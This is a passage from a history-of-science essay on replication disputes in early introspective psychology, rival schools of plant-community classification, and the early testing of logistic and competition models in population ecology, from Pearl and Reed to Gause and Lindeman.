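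In a training exercise, the published result is the standard. A student who gets a different answer checks the apparatus and tries again, which is a sensible way to learn but can't show that the published result is wrong. Mülberger also suspects that researchers often left experiments unpublished when they didn't come out as intended, because they distrusted their method, their subjects or their instruments. The successful repetitions in print are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests.

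Replication could also help someone of lower standing challenge an authority. Jastrow had compared the word associations of men and women and attributed some of the differences to women's "household instincts". At Wellesley College, Mary Calkins and her student Nevers repeated the study several times and got different data. They argued that any remaining minor differences could not be due to biology.

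### Wundt and Titchener on feeling

In 1896 Wundt proposed that feelings vary along three dimensions: pleasure to displeasure, excitement to calm, and tension to relaxation. Titchener, his most faithful follower, published a critique three years later. It relied on a student, "Herr W.", who had tried to observe all three dimensions in his own experience and found only pleasure and displeasure. One reviewer wrote that Titchener had brought the patient thinking of the expert Wundt "to zero with the greatest dispatch".

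Wundt answered in 1900 that this was not a proper repetition, because Titchener had left the observing to a student and had not recorded the bodily reactions that went with the feelings. Both were normal practice at Cornell, where researchers used trained students as observers and, since Irons's work, saw no point in such recordings.

Neither Titchener nor Wundt had strong evidence. Titchener had only one observer, and an observer who reports no feeling of tension may have overlooked it. Wundt had devised the theory and was one of his own preferred observers. In 1908 Titchener was still attacking the theory and was visibly upset at the breach with Wundt, his old teacher. They shared a model of good research, taken from physics and physiology, but it did not help them agree on what a replication had to include.

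### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described the general problem with replication in *Changing Order* (1985). When a second experiment contradicts a first, either the first result is wrong or the second experiment was not a proper copy. Deciding which requires knowing whether the second team did its work well, but the natural sign of good work is the right answer, which is what is in dispute. Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress*, summarised the reasoning as circular, since a correct outcome is one that comes from good apparatus, and good apparatus is whatever gives the correct outcome.

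Collins's main case was Joseph Weber's search for gravitational waves. Physicists could not be sure they had built a good detector until it gave the correct result, and they did not know whether the correct result was detecting waves or detecting nothing. Written reports don't solve the problem, because they leave out details and experimenters rely on skills they cannot fully put into words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*, Collins concluded that when a controversy runs deep, careers, reputations and institutions partly decide which view lasts. He has denied, however, arguing that replication is impossible or that Weber's critics behaved irrationally.

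The philosopher Hans Radder (1992), in *Experimental Reproducibility and the Experimenters' Regress*, called these claims one-sided. He thought researchers can usually break the circle by negotiating over whether an instrument is adequate and what kind of phenomenon it produces. They can also reach the same result by different methods, so it does not depend on one laboratory's special skills. Early in the twentieth century, for example, physicists tested Avogadro's hypothesis about the number of molecules in a gas using Brownian motion, alpha decay, X-ray diffraction and other unrelated processes.

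The philosopher Romina Zuppone, in a doctoral thesis on the regress, doubts that using different methods can settle a dispute over a failed repetition. Collins accepts different methods for confirming a result, but he thinks anyone trying to overturn one must copy the original experiment closely. Otherwise, the result's defenders can blame the failure on whatever was different.

Negotiation over instruments works best when both sides agree on a known signal for testing them. Physicists calibrated gravitational-wave detectors with electrostatic pulses, and Collins notes that Weber could have defended his claims longer if he had refused to accept that such pulses mimic the waves. In the dispute over feeling, the observer was the instrument. Titchener could test an observer's hearing with two whistles and a matching tone, but nobody could produce a known amount of tension and see whether Herr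 W. noticed it. Readings of the observer's pulse could not serve as a substitute, because the Cornell researchers did not accept them. Radder's reply therefore explains well why researchers could resolve the failures to replicate Ebbinghaus's results, but it gives less reason to expect that replication could settle the dispute over feeling.

Even an inconclusive repetition can be useful, however. The philosopher Uljana Feest studied the debate over the "Mozart effect", the claim that listening to Mozart improves spatial ability. When others could not find the effect, Frances Rauscher, who had first reported it, replied that it applied only to tasks involving both space and time, and that her critics had tested something else. The failures led her to state an assumption that others could then test. Wundt's reply to Titchener similarly made clear that Leipzig required an expert observer and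 a bodily record. An experiment at Cornell that met those conditions would have been more informative than further criticism.

### Thoughts without images

The best-known quarrel of the period was about whether people can think without mental images. Researchers at Würzburg, associated with the psychologist Oswald Külpe, asked observers to describe their thinking and concluded that some thoughts contained no images or sensations. In a modern example from Hurlburt and Akhter's *Unsymbolized thinking* (2008), a woman they call Abigail wonders whether her friend Julio will pick her up in his car or his truck. She knows exactly what she is wondering, but finds no words in her mind and no picture of Julio or either vehicle.

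Titchener held that thought consists of sensations and images. His observers at Cornell found at least a faint image whenever they looked hard enough. If the Würzburg group was right, his list of the mind's basic elements was incomplete.

Wundt objected to the Würzburg method as well as to the finding. Karl Bühler, a member of the group, gave observers an intellectual task or puzzle and then questioned them about the experience. In 1907 Wundt published an attack on such "interrogation experiments". He thought a great merit of experiments was that psychologists could repeat an experience as often as they wished. This is difficult with a puzzle, because someone who has solved it already knows the answer. He also wanted strict conditions that isolate one feature of experience at a time, but a person working on a puzzle is doing many things at once. Bühler defended the method the next year.

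In 1911, James Rowland Angell, who had earlier helped to sort out the reaction-time dispute, complained in *Imageless Thought* that the argument had sunk to "mere assertion and denial", though there were competent observers on both sides. Wundt blamed the Würzburg reports on bad observation and a false assumption, and Titchener blamed them on the stimulus error. Neither explanation gave an outsider a way to tell a faulty report from a sound one.

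Angell thought that either there were two kinds of mind, one of which could think without images, or one side was observing badly. He found bad observation easier to believe, though he admitted that the number of people reporting imageless thoughts was "suspiciously large". He suspected that they had overlooked silent words, very sketchy images or a feeling of bodily strain.

Robert Woodworth, the most persistent American defender of imageless thought, knew of such alternatives and insisted that they did not apply to him. He also looked for evidence in brain anatomy, inferring that because only a small part of the cortex receives signals from the senses, the rest might support thoughts with no sensory content. Angell answered that the other regions mainly connect the sensory areas with one another and with those that control movement. He thought such speculation was of little use to either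 side, and could only recommend waiting for a more decisive experiment or for more evidence to accumulate.

Part of the confusion was about words. Several writers cited the British psychologist George Stout as a believer in imageless thought, but Stout had meant only that the meaning of a thought is more than the image that carries it. Angell doubted that any reputable psychologist disagreed with that.

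Much later, Monson and Hurlburt (1993), in *A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy*, argued that misunderstanding explained most of the dispute. They reviewed the observers' reports from Würzburg and Cornell and concluded that the reports largely agreed, since observers in both places described thoughts in which they could find no image. The Würzburg group took these descriptions at face value, whereas the opposing camp might decide that the images were too faint to describe. If Monson and Hurlburt are right, the replication succeeded, and the two laboratories disagreed about what to call the result.

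Their argument needs some caution. Hurlburt studies everyday experience by giving people a beeper and interviewing them about what was in their minds when it sounded, so he has a stake in defending introspective reports. In a 2006 post on the Brains blog, also titled *Imageless Thought*, one reader found the argument provocative but the historical review "neither scholarly nor theoretically deep".

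The beeper studies help us judge Angell's choice between explanations. Among 30 American students, thoughts like Abigail's made up 22 per cent of the moments sampled. The share for individual students ranged from none, in eight of them, to 80 per cent. If people really differ this much, two laboratories with a few observers each could have honestly reported different things, and Angell dismissed the idea of different kinds of mind too quickly.

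The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that such reports are observations. He thinks people quickly infer what they must have been thinking and mistake the inference for something they noticed. Hurlburt and Akhter reply that some people report wordless thoughts even though they had believed such thoughts to be impossible, and that someone who was guessing would choose a more plausible answer. This is a good reply, but Hurlburt and Akhter admit that it doesn't rule out influence from the interviewer, and they ask for studies by unrelated investigators. They also don't try to distinguish a very faint image from no image, so the original disagreement remains unresolved.

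### Did the stalemate produce behaviourism?

On the usual account, the two camps reached opposite conclusions by the same method, so psychologists saw that introspection could not settle the matter and abandoned it. This fits a complaint John B. Watson made when he launched behaviourism in 1913. He objected that when someone failed to reproduce an introspective finding, psychologists blamed the observer's training instead of the apparatus or the conditions. Wundt's reply to Titchener is a fair example.

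Behaviourists changed the standard of evidence by accepting as data only what other people could also observe, so nobody had to decide whose account of a private experience to trust. Ebbinghaus's results could meet this standard because a second person could count the readings and check the recitation, but nobody else could check Herr W.'s report that he found no tension in his feelings.

The stalemate probably made this change more attractive, but it doesn't explain it by itself. In 1911 Angell, who had taught Watson at Chicago, described the deadlock in detail and still expected introspective psychologists to find a way out. Watson had made his name studying animals, which cannot report their experience, so he had reason to want a different standard whatever happened at Würzburg. The dispute was at least as much German as American, yet behaviourism took hold mainly in the United States.

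The Würzburg group seems to have broken up for other reasons. *Introspection and the Würzburg School* attributes its decline to the group's methods, its members' lives and the history of the period more than to any basic flaw in introspection. The group disappeared soon after its leading members died, as Külpe did in 1915, or went their separate ways. Hurlburt and Akhter call the imageless-thought dispute a major cause of introspection's fall but accept there were others. They have some reason to stress the dispute, since introspection is easier to revive if a misunderstanding helped bring it down.

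Behaviourists did not find out whether people can think without images. Watson argued in the 1920s that thinking is "merely talking, but talking with concealed musculature", which turned a question about experience into one about small bodily movements. A few pages later he allowed that the hands and internal organs also take part, and that when they dominate, "thinking takes place without words".

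## How did early plant ecologists compare work done by rival schools?

By the 1930s, botanists in the United States, southern France and Sweden were compiling careful records of vegetation that the other schools could not use. This happened even though plant ecologists' work should have been easier to check than psychologists', because anyone can walk into a wood and look at the same trees. The schools disagreed about which plots were worth counting and what the counts described, but they seldom accused one another of miscounting.

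### Counting instead of estimating

Nineteenth-century botanists mostly described vegetation in words, calling a species "abundant" or "scattered" based on their impressions. Roscoe Pound and Frederic Clements, two young botanists at the University of Nebraska, wanted numbers. They counted every plant in a marked plot called a quadrat, a method they introduced to ecology in 1898, according to *Accuracy of quadrat sampling in studying forest reproduction on cut-over areas*. In *Research Methods in Ecology* (1905), excerpted by the bookseller Blackwell's, Clements explained how to square off a plot with measuring tapes. The simplest record was a count of each species, but he preferred a chart of where the plants grew, because a reader could also get the counts from it.

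Counting could correct impressions formed by eye. In a hypothetical example, a botanist looks across a meadow of 10,000 square metres and notes that a tall purple flower is abundant and a small grey herb is scattered. She then marks out five plots, each one metre square, and counts the plants in them.

| Species | Plot 1 | Plot 2 | Plot 3 | Plot 4 | Plot 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple flower | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
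| Grey herb | 31 | 18 | 24 | 40 | 27 | 140 |

At averages of 28 and 1.2 plants per square metre, the meadow should contain roughly 280,000 of the herb and 12,000 of the flower, a ratio of about 23 to one. The Field Studies Council's *Frame quadrats* still warns students that people who judge by eye tend to overestimate plants in flower and underestimate low-growing ones.

The answer also depends on which plots are counted. Someone who marked only plot 2 would have recorded no purple flowers, and someone who marked only plot 3 would have put the ratio at eight to one. More plots would reduce this error, but they would not help a botanist who placed every plot where the vegetation looked typical, because that choice biases all the counts in the same direction. Ebbinghaus feared that his hopes would do the same to the results of his memory experiments.

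### Three schools and their plots

Nicolson (1983), in *The Development of Plant Ecology 1790-1960*, found an almost complete consensus among ecologists until the 1960s that vegetation came in natural units with real boundaries. The schools differed over what the units were.

Clements thought that the vegetation of a whole climatic region was a kind of organism. On bare rock or in a silting pond, one set of plants alters the ground and makes way for the next, a process called succession. Clements held that succession always led towards the most advanced vegetation the climate allowed, which he called the climax. He wrote that the climax community, or formation, "arises, grows, matures and dies" (quoted in Nicolson, 2013, *Community concepts in plant ecology*). By 1938 he needed only 14 formations to classify all the vegetation of the United States.

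Clements regarded any vegetation that looked wrong for its climate as either immature or left over from an earlier time. Hemlocks are conifers, for example, and he thought those in the eastern deciduous forest had survived from a period when northern forest reached further south. He therefore thought classification should be based on large tracts of undisturbed, mature vegetation. The theory made exceptions hard to find, because he could call almost any patch that didn't fit a stage on the way to the climax.

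Josias Braun-Blanquet, a Swiss botanist who trained at Zürich and Montpellier, worked with much smaller units, which he called associations. According to Westhoff and van der Maarel's *Braun-Blanquet approach* (1978), the school's central idea was to classify communities mainly by the species in them. Nicolson's thesis describes the procedure. The botanist first explored the area, then chose plots that looked uniform and representative, without testing either quality statistically. In each plot, which might cover four square metres, he listed every species, including mosses, lichens and fungi, and scored how much ground each one covered and whether it grew singly or in groups.

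Back in the laboratory, he sorted similar lists into tables and looked for "character species", plants that grew mostly in one association. He then returned to the field to check the tables against new plots. If the new plots didn't fit, he could describe another association.

This procedure looks circular, because a botanist must already know the associations to tell which species are faithful to them. Braun-Blanquet's followers answered that recognising character species was a craft best learned from a master, much as Wundt's students at Leipzig had relied on training. Rivals could object that Braun-Blanquet's pupils had simply learned to see his associations.

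The Uppsala school in Sweden also used small units, but recognised them by the form of the plants and by the species that dominated each layer. In the 1920s Einar Du Rietz and his colleagues laid many small quadrats within one uniform-looking patch and searched for "constants", species that turned up in at least nine-tenths of them. A constant might be useless to Braun-Blanquet because it could be common in many other communities, and one of his character species might be too rare to count as a constant.

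### Why the results could not be pooled

Rival schools could classify the same vegetation differently, and no rule could convert one classification into another. In 1881 the Finnish botanist Ragnar Hult described a moor where patches of lichen alternated with patches of heather, though he could find no chemical or physical difference in the ground beneath them. An Uppsala botanist would have called these two communities. Braun-Blanquet would have wanted full species lists, and would have separated the patches only if the lists differed in the way his method required. Clements would probably have treated both as minor parts of a much larger formation, or as stages on the way to it.

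Rival schools' methods produced very different counts of plant associations. Henry Conard, an American who helped translate Braun-Blanquet's textbook into English, used European methods in central Long Island and described 71 associations, while Clements recognised three in the entire deciduous forest of the eastern United States. The translators had tried to bring the two traditions together by adding some American results to the book, with Braun-Blanquet's approval.

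Early plant ecologists could admire a rival school's data and still find it unusable. Braun-Blanquet praised a prairie study by the botanist Steiger as a model of its school, with careful counts of the species, but thought it could not define a single association because Steiger had organised his data in Clements's system. Clements thought European plots were too small, and European vegetation too damaged by centuries of farming, to support a general classification. Nicolson argues that both men would have rejected random sampling as a way to settle the matter, since it would have included disturbed and mixed vegetation.

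One explanation is that each school fitted its methods to the local plants. Scandinavia, for example, has relatively few species, so dominant plants are a convenient guide there. Nicolson objects that Britain's vegetation is as broken up as continental Europe's and has similar species, yet British ecologists worked more like the Americans. He gives more weight to training and professional interests. Braun-Blanquet came from a tradition of identifying and classifying plants, whereas Clements modelled his work on physiology. Nicolson says he writes from a "social and relativistic perspective", which inclines him towards this kind of explanation, but local plants alone do not easily explain the British case.

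### Two congresses and an excursion

Botanists tried to agree on definitions at the 1910 International Botanical Congress in Brussels. The congress adopted a proposal from Charles Flahault of Montpellier and Carl Schröter of Zürich, who both taught Braun-Blanquet. An association had to have a definite set of species, a uniform appearance and a uniform habitat. The definition did not rank these requirements or limit how much a uniform community could vary, so botanists could accept it and keep their own methods. According to Westhoff's *Problems and use of structure in the classification of vegetation*, Braun-Blanquet started from this definition and then gave special weight to faithful species.

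The British botanist Arthur Tansley tried having members of rival schools examine the same plants together. In 1911 he organised the International Phytogeographic Excursion, which took botanists from Europe and North America, including Clements and Schröter, around the British Isles. The encyclopedia entry *Tansley, Sir Arthur George* reports his earlier complaint that botanists in different countries used several names for one thing and one name for several things. A joint visit is a good way to discover such confusions, because people can point at a heath and ask each other what they call it, but it can't show them which feature of the heath should define a unit of vegetation.

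In *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association* (1926), the American botanist Henry Gleason still wrote of ecologists' "apparently chronic inability" to agree on the nature and classification of associations.

The Amsterdam congress of 1935 reserved "association" for units defined by character species, as at Montpellier, and "sociation" for units defined by dominant species, as in Scandinavia. This dealt with part of Tansley's complaint, since readers could now tell which kind of unit an author meant, but they still had no way to convert one kind into the other.

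### The objection that there were no units

Gleason thought the schools could not agree on the natural units of vegetation because there were none. He first published this view in 1917 and developed it in 1926. He trusted ecologists' field observations, but thought their theories went far beyond what they had observed. He wrote that statistical study of any community would scarcely ever find two quadrats with exactly the same structure. One ecologist could therefore see a single association where another saw a mixture of several, and no observation would show which was right.

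His best example was the forest on the Mississippi floodplain. In south-eastern Minnesota, each mile of it looks just like the next. Further downstream, new species gradually appear and old ones drop out, until after several hundred miles the flora has almost completely changed. No ecologist would put the forests at the two ends in the same association, but there is no natural place to draw a line between them.

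Gleason explained this by the behaviour of individual plants, and concluded that an association was "merely a coincidence". Seeds travel, partly by accident, and grow wherever they can tolerate the conditions. Identical ponds dug in farmland might fill with different plants, such as cattails in one and bulrushes in another, just because different seeds arrived first. Neighbouring woods usually look alike because similar conditions have sorted seeds from the same local supply. Where soil or climate changes abruptly, so does the vegetation, which explains why many communities have clear edges.

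Gleason's argument accounted for both the regular patterns that other ecologists saw and the exceptions they ignored, but his 1926 paper contained almost no figures. He asked readers to imagine the ponds in his example and appealed to their own experience for most of the rest. One of his statistical arguments was also faulty. In 1925 he argued that plants must be distributed by chance because the number of species rises with area according to a formula, but plants arranged in other ways could also fit such a formula.

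According to Nicolson's thesis, Gleason was the only American who openly rejected natural units between 1917 and 1945. He gradually gave up ecology for plant classification at the New York Botanical Garden, so he was not there to press the case. The usual way of choosing plots also protected the prevailing view, because a botanist who leaves transitional belts out of the sample will find distinct communities whether or not they exist. Gleason complained that ecologists who treated the broad belt between oak forest and grassland in California as a mere transition either neglected it or did it "a scientific injustice".

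### Tansley's criticism of Clements

More ecologists listened to criticism from within the consensus. In *The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts and Terms*, Tansley (1935) called Clements by far the greatest individual creator of the modern science of vegetation. He agreed that mature plant communities resembled organisms closely enough to deserve the name "quasi-organism", but objected to treating the resemblance as a law. He was directly criticising John Phillips, an ecologist working in Africa, whose three articles in defence of Clements reminded him of "the exposition of a creed".

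Clements and Phillips allowed only one climax in each climate. Many ecologists knew of vegetation that seemed permanent but didn't match that climax, such as plants on unusual soils or continuously grazed land. Phillips explained the communities on unusual soils as either delayed stages or mere variations of the climax. Tansley replied that defining all permanent vegetation in a region as part of its climax removed the difficulty only by "making the facts fit the theory".

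Tansley also noticed an uneven standard of proof. European ecologists believed that rain could slowly wash nutrients out of the soil and turn forest into heath, which contradicted Clements's view that succession only moves forward. Clements doubted the European claim because it lacked strict proof. Tansley conceded that such proof would need long observation and controlled experiments, but pointed out that ecologists had only inferred many of the successions they already accepted.

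Tansley had not seen the African vegetation that Phillips and his critics disagreed about, and thought Phillips might be right about some of it. He recommended describing existing vegetation first and then seeing how well a hypothesis fitted. This was sound advice, but it didn't tell ecologists where to put their plots. He also proposed the term "ecosystem" for organisms together with their physical surroundings, so that ecologists could study the whole without calling it an organism.

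### Sampling along gradients

In 1947 Herbert Mason, Stanley Cain and Frank Egler reopened the question by separately criticizing the prevailing view. A better test followed in the 1950s, when ecologists began to sample vegetation without first sorting it into types. If communities are natural units, whole groups of species should appear and disappear together along a gradient, such as from dry ground to wet. If Gleason was right, each species should rise and fall in abundance at its own point.

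John Curtis and Robert McIntosh published a study of 95 stands of upland forest in Wisconsin in 1951. They gave each tree species in a stand an importance value, which combined its share of the trees, its share of the total trunk area and how regularly it occurred across the stand. The values for each stand added up to 300. They also gave each species a number from 1, for trees such as bur oak that grow in open, dry woods, to 10, for sugar maple, which thrives in deep shade. They multiplied each species' importance value by its number and added up the results to place the stand on a scale from 300 to 3,000. For example, a stand with importance values of 200 for white oak (number 4) and 100 for red oak (number 6) scores 800 + 600 = 1,400.

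The stands spread along the whole scale without falling into separate groups, and each species peaked in a different place. Curtis did not conclude that vegetation was random, since similar groups of species recurred. But he and McIntosh had calculated the species numbers from the same stands they then arranged, so some of the smoothness came from the method. They also left out disturbed forest, as their predecessors had, another judgement critics could question.

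Robert Whittaker's study of the Great Smoky Mountains, published in 1956, was less open to the charge of circularity. He took samples without regard to the recognised vegetation types and arranged them partly by altitude, which anyone can measure without looking at a plant. Again, most species were most abundant, and reached their limits, at different points. A believer in natural units could repeat this test on another mountain, because both sides could agree on the altitude and the names of the trees.

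These studies won most English-speaking ecologists over to Gleason's view, but classification remained useful. A forester, for example, may need a map with boundaries even where the forest changes gradually. In 1957 Curtis and Roger Bray published a technique, called ordination, for arranging samples by their overall similarity. According to *Classification of plant communities*, ecologists first saw ordination as opposed to classification and later came to see the two as complementary.

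### What the schools' training was worth

In 1962, Whittaker reviewed the schools in 239 pages with more than 1,700 references. He described seven major traditions, each with quarrelling branches, and concluded that a classification was "a cultural product" that people should judge by its use. This standard is reasonable for a forestry map but weaker as quality control, because a school can find its own system useful for decades without discovering that its units are artificial.

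The schools were good at teaching people to collect data consistently. Braun-Blanquet's students had to identify every plant in a plot, and one of these searches near Montpellier turned up *Sternbergia colchiciflora*, a small flower not previously recorded in France. Any botanist could confirm the find, whether or not they believed in plant associations.

Clements's training of ecologists was also productive, though it depended on a few people. In *Saving the Prairies* (1981), the historian Ronald Tobey treated Clements's circle as a school with a life cycle from 1895 to 1955. John Weaver, who had studied under Clements, continued the prairie work at Nebraska. Clements himself joined the Carnegie Institution in 1917, which cut him off from regular graduate students, and he rarely answered critics. During the 1930s drought, Weaver and Frederick Albertson used marked plots to document heavy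 losses in prairie grassland that the school had considered stable. Clements's theory could accommodate even these losses, since a drought might count as a temporary disturbance.

Later ecologists could reuse the schools' plot records without accepting the theories behind them. The European Vegetation Archive now holds more than a million such records, many of them in Braun-Blanquet's format. But his followers chose plots with uniform vegetation, so reanalyzing their records can't show what grew in the mixed areas they left out.

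## How did ecologists judge mathematical theory before they had agreed tests for it?

In the 1920s, while the vegetation schools argued about plots, a few biologists and mathematicians began writing equations for how populations grow. Most ecologists had little mathematical training and no settled way to tell a good equation from one that only looked impressive.

### A ceiling for the United States

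In 1920 Raymond Pearl, a biologist at Johns Hopkins University, and his mathematician colleague Lowell Reed proposed a law of population growth. They began with a warning, which Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reprints. A curve fitted to past counts, they wrote, need not reveal anything about the causes of growth. They therefore started from a hypothesis, that a population in a limited area grows in proportion both to its present size and to the room it has left:

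dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the population, r is its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K is the ceiling. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows by a steady percentage. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. This produces an S-shaped curve, called the logistic, which is steepest when N is half of K. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst had published the same law in 1838, but Pearl and Reed did not know of his work.

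They fitted the curve to the thirteen US censuses from 1790 to 1910 and obtained, in millions:

N = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32e^(−0.03134t))

where t is the number of years since 1780. For 1940, t is 160, the exponential term comes to about 0.447, and the forecast is 197.27 / 1.447, or 136.3 million. As t increases, the exponential term vanishes and the population levels off at just over 197 million.

The curve was within about a million of the count at all thirteen censuses, but this was weaker evidence than it looked, because Pearl and Reed had chosen three constants to make it fit. The British statistician Udny Yule, who admired their work, pointed out in 1925 that the early part of a logistic is almost the same as growth by a steady percentage. Early counts therefore contain little information about the ceiling, and eight of the thirteen censuses had counted less than a sixth of the fitted ceiling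 of 197 million. The fitted curve was steepest in about 1914, at 98.6 million people, but the last of the censuses, in 1910, had counted only 92 million. Pearl and Reed therefore had no data from the upper half of the curve, and inferred it by assuming that it mirrored the lower half.

Winsor (1932), in *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, saw no reason to expect one S-shaped curve with three constants to fit a wider range of data than another. The Gompertz curve, for example, is steepest at about 37 per cent of its ceiling. A population that grew fastest at 98.6 million would be heading for 197 million on a logistic and for nearly 270 million on a Gompertz. (Fitting a Gompertz to the censuses would also move the steepest point, so 270 million is only an illustration.)

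Pearl's sharpest critic was Edwin Bidwell Wilson, a Harvard physicist and a rival in research. Kingsland (1984) reports in *Raymond Pearl* that Wilson used Pearl's mistakes to damage his scientific credibility and in 1929 prevented his appointment as head of Harvard's Bussey Institution. Egerton, in *History of Ecological Sciences, Part 55*, credits the controversy with making biologists more sophisticated about quantifying populations. Pearl had invited close scrutiny. He claimed that his law covered all populations, and *Pearl's Prophetic Curve* reports that he promoted it as a forecasting tool, which planners and policymakers considered essential.

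In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) checked the forecast against three new censuses and then fitted a second curve to all the counts up to 1940. The second curve had a ceiling of 184 million people. The later counts below come from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*.

| Year | First curve (millions) | Second curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
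|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 106.1 | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 120.1 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The 1930 forecast was a success, only 0.4 million out after twenty years. The second curve fitted the sixteen censuses to 1940 better than the first, but it gave worse forecasts for every later year in the table. By 1970 the population had passed both curves' ceilings. Texas A&M University's logistic fit to the censuses from 1790 to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million.

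Pearl and his colleagues had always said that the curve would hold only if there was no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the conditions of growth, and that they would calculate a new curve if there was. Some allowance for change seems reasonable, since nobody in 1920 could have foreseen the baby boom. But they looked for evidence of such changes in the census counts themselves, so they could always take a failed forecast as a sign that conditions had changed. Clements had protected his theory of the climax in much the same way.

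### Gause's test tubes

The British zoologist James Gray argued in 1929 that biologists should directly study what controls a population's growth before writing equations for it. Georgii Gause, a young Moscow biologist, took this advice. His teacher, Vladimir Alpatov, had worked in Pearl's laboratory, and Gause hoped to follow him there. When the Rockefeller Foundation turned him down for a fellowship because he was only 22, he set out to improve his chances by writing a book.

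Gause began the simplest experiment in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) with five *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled animal, in a tube holding half a cubic centimetre of food medium. He counted them daily for six days, and their numbers levelled off at about 375. From the fitted logistic he calculated that each animal could add 2.309 per day in an uncrowded tube. On the second day, when the curve gave 137 animals, they could have added 317 a day at that rate. Only 63 per cent of the 375 places in the tube were still vacant, so the actual rate was 200 a day.

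Gause knew that this agreement proved little. In separate experiments with yeast, he measured what was slowing growth and found it matched the resistance he had calculated from the logistic. He concluded that the equation described a real mechanism. This is better evidence than Pearl had for the United States population, though it covers only single-celled organisms in tubes. Royama's *Logistic Law of Population Growth* (2021) still describes the classical logistic of Verhulst, Pearl and Reed as an empirical law without a theoretical basis.

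For two competing species, Gause extended the logistic. The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra had published equivalent equations in 1926, and the American Alfred Lotka also analysed them:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − αN₂)/K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − βN₁)/K₂

Each species grows in proportion to its own numbers and to the places still open to it, which both species can fill. The coefficient α is the number of the first species' places that one individual of the second takes up, and β is the number of the second species' places that one individual of the first takes up. If the two species need entirely different things, both coefficients are zero and each grows as if it were alone.

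Both species can survive if each can recover when it is rare and the other is at its ceiling. The first species can recover only if K₁ is greater than αK₂, and the second only if K₂ is greater than βK₁. With ceilings of 100 and both coefficients at 0.5, both conditions hold, and the populations settle at about 67 each. But if the two species live on exactly the same things, one individual of the second always uses as much as α individuals of the first, so β must equal 1/α. The second condition then becomes αK₂ greater than K₁, which contradicts the first, so one species has to disappear.

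Gause tested the theory by growing species separately and then together. *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* each reached a stable population alone, but *P. caudatum* died out when he put them together. It survived with a third species, *P. bursaria*. The textbook explanation, given in Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, is that the first two fed mainly on floating bacteria and *P. bursaria* mainly on yeast. Growth rates alone would have predicted the wrong winner between the first two. In *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth of a mixed population*, Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster when there was room, but *P. aurelia* was better at withstanding waste products.

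Gause had less success with predators. Lotka and Volterra had predicted that the numbers of predators and prey would rise and fall in endless cycles. Gause found no such cycles in his first experiments and reported this in the book and in a note in *Science*. He also questioned their assumption that each predator's rate of increase rose in direct proportion to the number of prey. In practice it levelled off once prey were plentiful, so Gause wrote a new term for it. Later in 1934, in *Experimental Demonstration of Volterra's Periodic Oscillations in the Numbers of Animals*, he reported finding the cycles with different organisms. Each part of Gause's theory stood for something he could measure in a tube, so a failed prediction gave him something specific to investigate. When Pearl's forecast failed, by contrast, he and his colleagues changed the constants and kept the same equation.

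The competition experiments became a model because they were small, quick and easy to repeat, and a simple count made the result clear. The American ecologist Thomas Park later ran similar experiments with flour beetles. Ecologists still call Gause's result the competitive exclusion principle. The principle was harder to test outdoors. In the 1950s Robert MacArthur studied five closely related species of warbler that shared the same conifer forests in the north-eastern United States, which seemed to violate it. He found that they divided up the forest in subtle ways. This supports the principle only modestly, because any two species differ in some way, so a determined defender can always find a difference to explain why they coexist.

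In January 1934 I. I. Prezent, a Stalinist ecologist in the Soviet Union, denounced Gause and Alpatov for using mathematics at all.

### Lindeman and the imaginary lakes

A whole lake could not be studied in a laboratory, so Raymond Lindeman, a graduate student at the University of Minnesota, spent five years with his wife Eleanor sampling the plants, plankton, worms, insect larvae and fish of one shallow, weedy lake. He then sorted its inhabitants into trophic levels, or steps in the food chain, and expressed what passed between them as energy, which let him calculate the efficiency of each step. If plants capture 1,000 units of energy in a year and the animals that eat them take in 100, that step is 10 per cent efficient. Lindeman used such figures to propose general principles about how lakes change as they fill in and turn to land.

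Lindeman knew that the data were thin. In September 1941 he wrote to a former teacher that he would probably be accused of having "hazarded a great deal of theory on very little information". By then he was at Yale, working with the lake ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who had urged him to submit the paper to *Ecology*. This account comes from Cook's *Raymond Lindeman and the Trophic-Dynamic Concept in Ecology* (1977), which draws on Lindeman's papers.

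The referees were Chancey Juday and Paul Welch, the two most prominent lake scientists in the country, and both recommended rejecting Lindeman's paper. Juday complained of "imaginary lakes" and thought Lindeman would have reached different conclusions if he had studied fifty or a hundred of Minnesota's lakes instead of one unusual lake. Welch thought that a journal should seldom give space to "desk produced" papers and suggested that Lindeman put this one aside for ten years. In November Thomas Park, the journal's zoological editor, rejected it.

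Hutchinson wrote to Park four days later. Studying one lake properly took two or three years, he argued, so asking one person to cover fifty was "ironical rather than practical". He also thought that researchers without a theory collect the wrong data. At Linsley Pond, a small lake, he had found that the shape of the basin affected how some dissolved substances were distributed with depth. He could not tell whether the same was true elsewhere in North America, because nobody had taken samples close enough together. Even if all of Lindeman's principles proved false, Hutchinson wrote, disproving them would produce information that ecologists probably could not get any other way.

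Hutchinson was hardly neutral. He was a consulting editor of the journal, and he told Park that he had supplied much of the material at the end of the paper. Juday and Welch read his comments and did not change their minds. Park sent a revised version to a third reader, his Chicago colleague W. C. Allee, who was unenthusiastic but did not oppose it. Park accepted the paper in March 1942, writing that "Time is a great sifter in these matters". Lindeman died that June, aged 26, before the paper appeared.

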